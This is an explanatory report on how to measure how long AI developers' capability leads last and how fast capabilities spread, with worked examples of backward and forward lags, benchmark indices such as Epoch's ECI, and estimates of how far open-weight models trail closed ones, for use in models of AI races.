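# Estimating how long AI leads last and how fast capabilities spread, for use in models of AI races

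## What race models need to know about leads and imitation

AI developers compete to build the most capable models, and each has to decide how much time to spend making one model safe before moving on to the next. Economists and AI safety researchers study that decision with race models, which are formal models or simulations of competing developers who choose how fast to go and how careful to be. A race model needs numbers for how far ahead the leader is, how long its lead lasts and how quickly the others copy it. Researchers need these numbers to estimate how soon rivals would catch up if the leader slowed down for safety.

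In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the delay "very substantial" for so close a race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought its effect would be much smaller. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

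They also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expected that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Both positions depend on an estimate of how long a lead would last if the leader started using it for safety work.

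### The terms

In a hypothetical race between two developers, the leader's best model scores 150 on a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score, and the follower's best model scores 140. The *frontier* is the best score of any model available on a given date, so here it is 150. Outsiders can use a *closed model*, such as Claude, only through its developer's service. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek put online in January 2025.

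The *lead* is the distance between leader and follower, measured in points or in months. If the leader scores 150 and the follower scores 140, the lead is ten points. There are two ways to measure it in months. The *backward lag* is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. If the leader first scored 140 six months ago, the backward lag is six months. The *forward lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the follower gets to 150 nine months from today, the forward lag is nine months, but nobody can know that today.

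*Lead persistence* is how long a lead survives, or how slowly it shrinks. A ten-point lead that shrinks to seven points in a year is more persistent than one that shrinks to two. The *diffusion rate* is the share of the remaining gap that a follower closes per year by imitation. If the rate is one half and the leader stops improving, imitation alone cuts a ten-point gap to five points after one year and two and a half after two. *Calibration* means setting a model's parameters to agree with measured data. For example, a modeller might adjust the diffusion rate until the simulated follower trails by the same six months as the real one.

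How long a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on the forward lag, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. Past scores give the backward lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the two can differ greatly. In an example from the economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower has a backward lag of six months when the leader stops completely, and it then needs twelve months to catch up. The follower advances through both its own research and imitation, but imitation helps less as there is less left to copy, so near the end almost all of its progress comes from its own, slower research. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, though the backward lag is still six. The six-month and twelve-month figures are both judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures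 Project, so the example shows how the two lags can differ but is not a forecast.

A slowdown by the leader can hold back the follower in other ways too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.) But the forward lag can also shrink suddenly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can close most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets.

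### What a bigger gap does to risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early race model that does not include time. In it, *n* teams each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability level *c* at random between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

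Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the second can beat it only by dropping below *s* − Δ, and then its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ. If the second team doesn't undercut the leader, its expected utility is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains by undercutting when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the second team gains nothing by undercutting, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*.

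So a larger capability gap makes the race safer. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at a gap of 0.2 and 50 percent at a gap of 0.5, and at a gap of 1 the leader can take every precaution. Lower enmity also makes the race safer. At *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster at a gap of 0.2 falls to 60 percent.

A measured lead is hard to put into this formula because the model measures capability in units of safety, which no benchmark does. A gap of 0.2 means that the second team has to give up 0.2 more safety than the leader just to draw level. To convert a benchmark lead into these units, someone would have to work out how many index points a developer gains by skipping precautions, and that requires separate evidence.

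Knowing the gap also changes how teams behave. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average chance of disaster of one half when no team knows any capability, including its own, and two thirds when all capabilities are public. In this model, good measurements of who is ahead could do harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests the opposite. Its two firms choose their speed continuously, and they find it harder to keep to a slow pace if each firm's capabilities stay hidden for a while before deployment. The results probably differ because these firms can respond to each other over time, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once.

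Later models represent the lead differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the frontrunner's advantage Δ sets its chance of winning when both sides pause, by the formula 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ stands for technological uncertainty. A lead as large as σ gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead twice as large gives 88 percent. The same lead can therefore be nearly decisive or nearly worthless, depending on σ, which is no easier to measure than the lead itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in rounds, in which a company moves forward by 1.0 if it plays safe and by 1.5 if it does not. A safe company that starts three units ahead of an unsafe one loses half a unit a round, so its lead is gone after six rounds. This model does show how long a lead lasts, in rounds, but its follower learns nothing from the leader and moves at the same speed however far behind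 it is.

### Catching up by imitation

Economists who study growth had already given imitation its own parameter in their models. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) examines whether competition and imitation are good for economic growth. It models ordinary industries, each with two firms. One firm may be some number of steps ahead, and each step reduces the labour it needs per unit of output by the same factor. A laggard must catch up with the leader before it can take the lead.

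In the 2000 working-paper version of Aghion and colleagues' model, a leader moves one more step ahead at rate *x*, and a follower catches up at rate *x* + *h*.

The letter *x* stands for research effort, expressed as the chance per unit of time that an innovation arrives. If *x* is 0.5 a year, the firm waits two years on average. Each firm chooses its own *x* and uses β*x*²/2 units of labour to achieve it, where β is a constant that scales the labour needed, so doubling *x* takes four times as much labour. The letter *h*, which is zero or more, stands for the ease of imitation. It adds to the rate at which the follower catches up without requiring any labour, so a follower that does no research still catches up at the rate *h*. If *x* and *h* are both 0.5 a year, the follower's average wait is one year instead of two. The economists interpret a high *h* as the absence of legal obstacles,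 particularly patents, to using a rival's discoveries.

This *h* is related to the diffusion rate but differs from it because, in the model, a single success closes the whole gap, however wide. If the leader stands still, a value of *h* that gives an idle follower an even chance of catching up within a year leaves half the gap after a year on average, and so does a diffusion rate of one half. But with *h* the follower has either caught up completely or not moved, while with the diffusion rate it has reliably closed half the gap. This difference averages out across a whole economy, but not in a race among a handful of AI developers.

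Imitation also affects how hard firms try in the first place. In the simplest version of the model, where no firm can be more than one step ahead, two firms that are level choose an effort *x*₀ that solves

*x*₀²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x*₀ = Γ/β,

where *r* is the interest rate and Γ is the extra profit from getting ahead. Since *h* is simply added to *r*, a firm marks down a lead that its rival will soon copy just as it marks down money that arrives late. The easier the imitation, the less effort a level firm makes. Even so, Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation nearly always raises growth, because it brings more industries back to the level state, in which both firms are pushing the technology forward. A great deal of imitation drives growth towards zero.

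*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, racing labs slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. No lab can get ahead, so none has a prize to hurry for, and each bears all of the danger that its own research adds. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and labs keep some research private. Still, the result means that a modeller who uses the wrong imitation rate will get both the catch-up time and the leader's reason for racing wrong.

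### Why modellers assumed these numbers

When Armstrong and colleagues modelled an AI race in 2013, the machine the teams were racing to build did not exist, so there was nothing to measure. They remarked that people in AI knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That left the teams "effectively ignorant" of their own capabilities, let alone a rival's.

Modellers could also manage without data as long as they asked only which way an effect goes. For example, they can show that a larger Δ lowers risk at any level of enmity, until the leader is already fully safe, without knowing the true value of *e*. Later models were also built without data. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of *W* development rounds with a market benefit *b* and a disaster probability *p*, all of them free parameters, and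 the speeds of 1.0 and 1.5 in the 2026 game are stipulated too. This approach works well for finding the direction of an effect, but developers can't use it to estimate whether they have six weeks to spare or a year.

Researchers could begin to measure leads and imitation once several developers were releasing successive models and testers were running them all on the same benchmarks. They can now find when each developer first passed a given score, track a gap from quarter to quarter, and check whether laggards improve faster than leaders.

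*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) makes that last check by relating the capability of a developer's new model, in each category of tasks, to that of the model it replaces and that of the best rival model. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged. If they were mainly copying the best rival, one might expect a stronger rival to go with a stronger new model, but the study found no evidence of this with the old model's capability held fixed. Diminishing returns could produce the same catch-up without imitation, since weaker models have easier gains left to make. The study notes that its data cannot identify the mechanism.

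We can now observe the follower's total progress, but not how much of it comes from research and how much from copying. In Gan's example, imitation supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has observed that figure; it follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time.

### Three things that spread

When people say that an AI capability has spread, they may mean that more developers can build a model with that capability, that more people can use one, or that more can afford to run one on a large scale. These changes often happen at different times and affect different people.

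The ability to build an AI model spreads through knowledge. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models. Google developed the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. The imitation term *h* and the diffusion rate both describe this kind of spread. A race model of who reaches the next level first needs an estimate of it.

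Access to a finished model can spread within hours. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model immediately, and so can a thief who steals the weights. They still have to learn how to build the next one, though access helps by giving them something to distil. For questions about misuse, the relevant lag is in access, and it differs between groups of users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that keeping a model back delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding can delay the defenders more.

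Running a model cheaply takes chips, electricity and money, and these spread slowest of all if the owner of the chips does not want to share them. If two countries have equally good models but one can run many times as many copies, that country has a large advantage. Parrack argues that this is America's real advantage over China, and that its research lead matters less. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise separates technology, deployment, and hardware and capital in a model of competing blocs. The model is meant to show when the blocs converge and when an early lead in AI grows because capability, use and reinvestment reinforce one another. In the second case, a follower might copy every new AI model within months and still fall further behind because it lacks enough machines to run them.

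## Turning benchmark scores into months of lead

Timing the spread of a capability requires a way to tell when the follower has caught up with the leader. A single benchmark works only for a while, because the best models eventually all score near the maximum and the results no longer separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate in this way within years or even months of their introduction. Developers also report results on different tests. Researchers therefore estimate where each model lies on a scale that covers many benchmarks, then look up when each developer first reached a given point on it.

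### Placing models and tasks on one line

Most of these scales use item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In AI testing, the models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks take the place of the exam questions. In the simplest version, each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

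*p* = σ(θ − δ).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. That chance rises to 73 percent if the model's capability is one unit higher, and to 88 percent if it is two units higher. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the task.

Testers estimate all the θ and δ values by finding those that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. Suppose model A solves half of a set of easy tasks, model B solves 88 percent of the easy tasks and half of a harder set, and model C solves 88 percent of the harder set. B is then two units above A, and C is two units above B. So C is four units above A, although nobody gave A and C the same test. Comparisons between models released years apart depend on long chains of these indirect comparisons.

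The formula uses only the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave every probability unchanged. Whoever builds an index can therefore choose its zero point, and can also rescale its units.

Statisticians call this version the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, singles it out because, where it holds, the distance between two models is the same whichever tasks a tester uses to compare them. It holds only if capability is more or less one thing. But a model can be better at mathematics than at writing software, and a single score doesn't show this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a model that scores 155 on its index overall but does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model scoring 160. Epoch AI also estimates that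 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those five points are worth about four months, and a follower could be that much closer to the leader in one field than it is overall.

### Four ways to build a score

Epoch's index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which is an addition to the Rasch model. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models of similar capability more sharply, but it can tell models apart only over a narrower range of capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML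 and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a central score with a 90 percent range. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses only benchmark results. This matters for measuring leads because including release dates or computing power would partly build into the index the trend that researchers want to find.

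Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch adjusts the raw scores before fitting, so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score counts as one. The first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three lower tiers, so Epoch treats 57 percent on it as a perfect score. If testers ran a model at several settings, Epoch uses the best result on each benchmark.

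The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that evaluates advanced models, applies the one-parameter formula to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). Its data cover 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted domains, including cybersecurity and mathematics. CAISI reports the results on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any given task. It scores GPT-5.5 at 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. That difference multiplies the odds by about 4.2, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 81 percent of the tasks on which Opus 4.6 has an even chance.

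Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes two indices that are easy to confuse. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight on each of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It doesn't estimate difficulty, and some of the weights reflect a view of what makes a model useful. For example, 5 percent of the index goes to not guessing when the model doesn't know the answer. The Progress Index, which the company's *AI Trends* uses for comparisons over time, is an item response estimate across the company's evaluations.

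Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures capability in hours of human work. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. The curve has the same form as the item response formula, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the human time rather than on how other models did on it.

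The human completion times behind METR's horizons are also uncertain. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the average as exact, even when few people tried the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to account for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's data are therefore safer for comparing models than for predicting how long a task a given model can complete. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

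### Five measures of one lead

Once every model has a score and a date, there are at least five ways to express a lead, and they can give quite different numbers for the same pair of developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives enough data for a worked example using the Progress Index. The follower is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set the frontier at 368.

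The *vertical gap* is the lead in points. On 3 December it was 368 − 337, or 31 points. It can be calculated without past scores, but it means little to anyone who doesn't know how fast the index usually rises. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 at 57 on the Intelligence Index and the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 60. The gap was only three points, but by Raschka's count Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

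The *release-day backward lag* is the backward lag on the day the follower releases its model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1, and published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1, so the model's release-day backward lag depends on which date counts as the release. By 3 December the backward lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. The November date is the right one for estimating when outsiders could run such a model on their own machines. Even the October date is too late for estimating when Moonshot could build one, because the model must have existed before the announcement.

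Raschka's other release-day lags are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. Including the two Kimi models, the five lags range from about two to six months in no obvious order, so any one of them would be a poor guide to the next.

The *average backward lag* is the mean of the lags on each day of a period. Between releases, the lag grows by one day each day, and it drops when the follower releases a better model. From 4 November to 3 December, the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro rose steadily from 64 to 93 days, so its average over that period was 78.5 days. Epoch AI uses a daily average to compare open and closed models.

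To find the *distance between trend lines*, a researcher fits one straight line to the leader's best models over time and another to the follower's, then measures the horizontal gap between them. CAISI fits such lines to American and Chinese models and puts the American lead at about eight months. The method uses several models on each side, so the result doesn't depend on any one release, but the Kimi example alone isn't enough to calculate it. The method also assumes progress is steady enough for a straight line to describe.

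On 3 December, nobody could yet measure the *forward lag* from the release of Fable 5.2, because no open-weight model had reached 368. Fable 5.2 had been out for 24 days, so it was only known that the lag would be more than 24 days.

A simple case shows how these measures are related. Suppose the leader is at 150 and gains 14 points a year, while the follower is at 143 and gains 12. The vertical gap is seven points. The leader was at 143 half a year ago, so the backward lag is six months. The follower will need seven months to gain the same seven points, so the forward lag is seven months. In general,

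backward lag = gap ÷ leader's speed,

forward lag = gap ÷ follower's speed.

The backward and forward lags are equal only if both developers improve at the same speed. A year later in this example, the gap is nine points, the backward lag is 7.7 months and the forward lag is nine months. The forward lag also depends on the assumption that the follower would keep improving at the same speed if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower would slow down because it would gradually run out of things to copy.

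### Gaps that have not closed yet

Statisticians call an observation like "more than 24 days" censored. In medical trials, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. The usual mistake is to leave those patients out. Suppose a follower has matched three of the leader's advances, after three, four and five months, but has not matched a fourth after ten. The average of the three finished gaps is four months. Including the fourth at its present length raises the average to 5.5 months, which is a minimum because the fourth gap is still growing.

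Studies that count only closed gaps can understate how long leads last. On the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 closed a gap that had lasted 130 days, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) But R1 didn't catch up on WeirdML, where *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not matched o1's advance after 11 months. A study of closed gaps would include the four-month gap and omit the WeirdML gap, which was already more than twice as long.

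*How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measures the lag between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open model to do so. Because some lags are unfinished, it dates each finished lag by the open model's release rather than the closed model's. If it used the closed model's date, the most recent closed models could contribute only short lags, since longer ones would still be unfinished, and open models would always seem to have just started catching up. Using the open model's date makes current and past figures comparable, but the figures still leave out any threshold that open models never reach.

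This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's because a strong new open model may cross several thresholds at once, and closed models passed the lower ones earlier. For example, it put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. When a reader questioned this figure, the reply was that the model itself was closer than that, but it had closed a gap that had lasted ten months. Both numbers are correct. Raschka's method measures how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as the new one, while this method measures how long one of the leader's older advantages lasted. The second is closer to lead persistence in a race model.

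### Why daily averages come out longer

A daily average of a follower's lag gives more weight to long gaps between releases, because they contain more days and the lag keeps growing until the next release. Suppose a follower releases two models, each three months behind on release day, and replaces the first after two months and the second after eight. The average release-day lag is three months. But the first model's lag grows from three months to five, and the second's from three to eleven, so the daily average over all ten months is 6.4 months.

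Both figures are valid, but they suit different purposes. The daily average is the right measure of how far behind the follower would be if a crisis could come on any day. The release-day lag is better for estimating how soon a rival can produce its own version of a new model. A modeller who takes 6.4 months as the time needed for copying would understate the speed of imitation by more than half. Changes in the release-day lag also need careful interpretation, because a developer can shorten it by holding a model back until it's better, or lengthen it by releasing small improvements often.

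### Lucky scores and missing models

Every benchmark result contains some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have been lucky. Suppose that ten closed models would each average 48 percent on a benchmark, with random errors of about two points. The chance that at least one of them reaches 50 percent is about 82 percent, compared with 16 percent for a single open model of the same quality. The recorded date for closed models reaching the threshold would therefore tend to be too early, making the gap look too long. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this bias and notes that most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

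To account for chance in its benchmark results, Epoch resamples them and recomputes the index each time. It counts an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is lenient. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score would raise Epoch's estimate of the average lag for early 2026 from four months to six. When scores are noisier, more models pass the 5 percent test, so poorer data make open models look closer to the frontier.

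In Epoch's table, the uncertainty in a single model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has a central ECI of 157.3. The first closed model above that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the backward lag is 133 days. The 90 percent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, it would only have matched GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and the lag would be 217 days. At the top, it would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would be 84 days. This calculation treats the closed models' scores as exact, although they are uncertain too.

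A model missing from the data can distort the measured lead as much as a lucky score can. If Epoch had never tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed models above 157.3 would have been GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from 23 April, and the lag would again be 84 days, seven weeks shorter than with GPT-5.4 Pro included. *How far behind are open models?* tries to prevent this by rejecting a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the gap. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make these judgments and overruled it in some cases, always to accept a gap that it had rejected. That's reasonable, but it means the result depends partly on opinion.

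### When the index changes

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, from 4.0 to 5.0.1, as the company replaced tests, changed weights or corrected the grading. Scores from different versions therefore can't be plotted on the same graph. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 under version 4.0. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model to date, with a score of 51 under version 4.1. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that open-weight models had got worse.

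The June figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which avoids mixing versions by using version 4.1 for every model. But its tests are hard enough to separate the models of 2026, so most models from 2023 and 2024 score close to the bottom, where a few lucky answers can change their order. yaroslavvb left out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above larger models of its time that were clearly stronger.

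The choice of benchmarks can change the measured lag a lot. By yaroslavvb's measure, the longest lag was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. On the ECI, which also uses older and easier benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and Claude 3 Opus 127. The first closed models at DeepSeek-V3's level were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview from September 2024, so the lag falls to about three and a half months. The ECI is probably the better guide for that period because it includes tests on which 2024 models scored neither near zero nor near the maximum. Since the 9.8-month peak disappears on the ECI, it isn't strong evidence that open-weight models have been catching up since then.

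Item response scores depend less on the choice of tests, but they also change. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, which can shift a model's score even when its own data have not changed. Two of Epoch's tables give the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores of 146.7 and 145.8. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about three weeks of progress. This hardly matters for a lead of eight months, but it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether a six-week pause is safe.

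### Months and points when progress speeds up

The size of a vertical gap depends on how the index spaces its points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares a graph of the ECI, which rises in a nearly straight line, with a graph of METR's time horizons, which curves steeply upwards. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5. On the ECI the same step is five points, from 150 to 155, and nobody has shown that either scale is the true one.

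Backward lags avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every time horizon with its logarithm would change all the vertical gaps, but not the date on which the leader first passed the follower's level. This is a good reason to measure leads in months, though the distance between trend lines does depend on the scale, since a line that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

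The same lead in months means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The leader's time horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times that of a follower with a backward lag of *L* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a lag of seven months, the leader can do tasks twice as long as the follower can if the doubling time is seven months, and 3.85 times as long if it is 3.6 months.

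Conversely, if the leader can always do tasks twice as long as the follower can, the backward lag falls from seven months to 3.6 as progress speeds up. A graph of lags would then show the leader's advantage roughly halving, even though the ratio between their task lengths hadn't changed.

Other measures suggest that progress has sped up, though they disagree about how much. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for the models of one company, based on Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores. For capabilities more generally, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that they are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

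Epoch's table shows a smaller speedup for publicly available models. The frontier gained 12.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then 18.2 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The comparison is rough because each rate depends on just two models, and Epoch describes the whole period with a single straight line. Even this speedup would have cut a follower's backward lag from 6.6 months to 4.6 if the follower stayed seven points behind the leader throughout.

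The measured lag may also mislead a leader deciding how long it can pause, because the two sides may not speed up together. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, perhaps because it uses its own models for research, while the follower's still doubles every seven. If the follower is one doubling behind, the leader was at the follower's current level 3.6 months ago (the backward lag), but the follower will take seven months to reach the leader's current level (the forward lag). The leader could then pause for almost twice as long as the measured lag suggests, as long as the follower didn't speed up too.

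## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Many studies have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. They compare the highest-scoring model of each kind on a given day, so the developer on either side can change. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top score at the start of 2026, lost it to Google on 19 February and took it back two weeks later. A single company's lead over open-weight models is therefore usually shorter than the published gap.

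### Epoch's three estimates

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. This estimate is hard to compare with later ones because it predates the ECI and drew on separate benchmarks and on how much computation developers had used in training.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published the first estimate based on the ECI, finding that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90 percent interval: 7 to 11).

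The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. The first average covers almost three years, and the second covers only five months. The index's scale has also changed. In October, Epoch compared its seven-point gap to the distance between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. They were just under six points apart in its table at the time, but are only 2.7 points apart in the May table. The seven-point gap on the older version of the index therefore can't be compared directly with the eight-point gap on the newer one.

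### Four months or six

The four-month figure depends heavily on Epoch's lenient rule, which requires an open-weight model to beat an older frontier model in only 5 percent of the resampled versions of the index. The stricter rule, which requires a higher central score, gives six months. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, or about 2.3 points in two months, so on average the lenient rule lets an open-weight model count as level with a closed model that scores about two points higher.

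One can check this by hand with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out on 18 November 2025, so the closed frontier had been above Kimi K2.6's level for at least 153 days, or five months. By 28 May, the last day in Epoch's analysis, that had grown to 191 days, a little over six months.

Under the lenient rule, Kimi K2.6 could count as level with a later model. Its 90 percent range, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps most of Gemini 3 Pro's range and most of that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released on 11 December and scored 154.2. If Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro in one sample out of twenty, its lag on release day falls to 130 days at most. The overlap doesn't show whether it does, because Epoch compares the two models within each sample, where some of their errors cancel out.

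The lenient rule is reasonable for testing whether the data can rule out that an open-weight model has caught up. But the input to a race model should be the most likely lag, and six months is the better estimate of that.

The eight-point gap also fits a lag of six months better than one of four. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, a difference of about eight points. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points takes about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to six to nine and a half months.

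An average also hides how much the gap changes from one release to the next. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, it was 6.0 points behind the frontier. By 5 March, after three rounds of closed releases, it was 9.5 points behind. Kimi K2.6 cut the gap to 6.1 points on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8 three days later. A modeller who based a simulation's starting lead on a single day that spring could have chosen a figure about 50% larger than on another day.

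Epoch gives two reasons why even its own figures may be too low. Leading closed developers do not always release their best models, which affects every estimate based on public scores. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* measures how long open-weight models took to cross each score threshold on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. A benchmark is private if its owner keeps the questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The study puts open-weight models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

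The study uses about 110 measured gaps, counting each pair of models only once per benchmark. It draws one smoothed curve through the public gaps and another through the private ones. Over more than three years, 110 gaps average about three a month for both curves combined, so the latest figures depend on only a few models.

Developers could have caused the difference between the curves by training on public questions, either deliberately or by failing to remove them from their training data. The study's tentative explanation is some combination of the two. It also suggests, as speculation, that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them.

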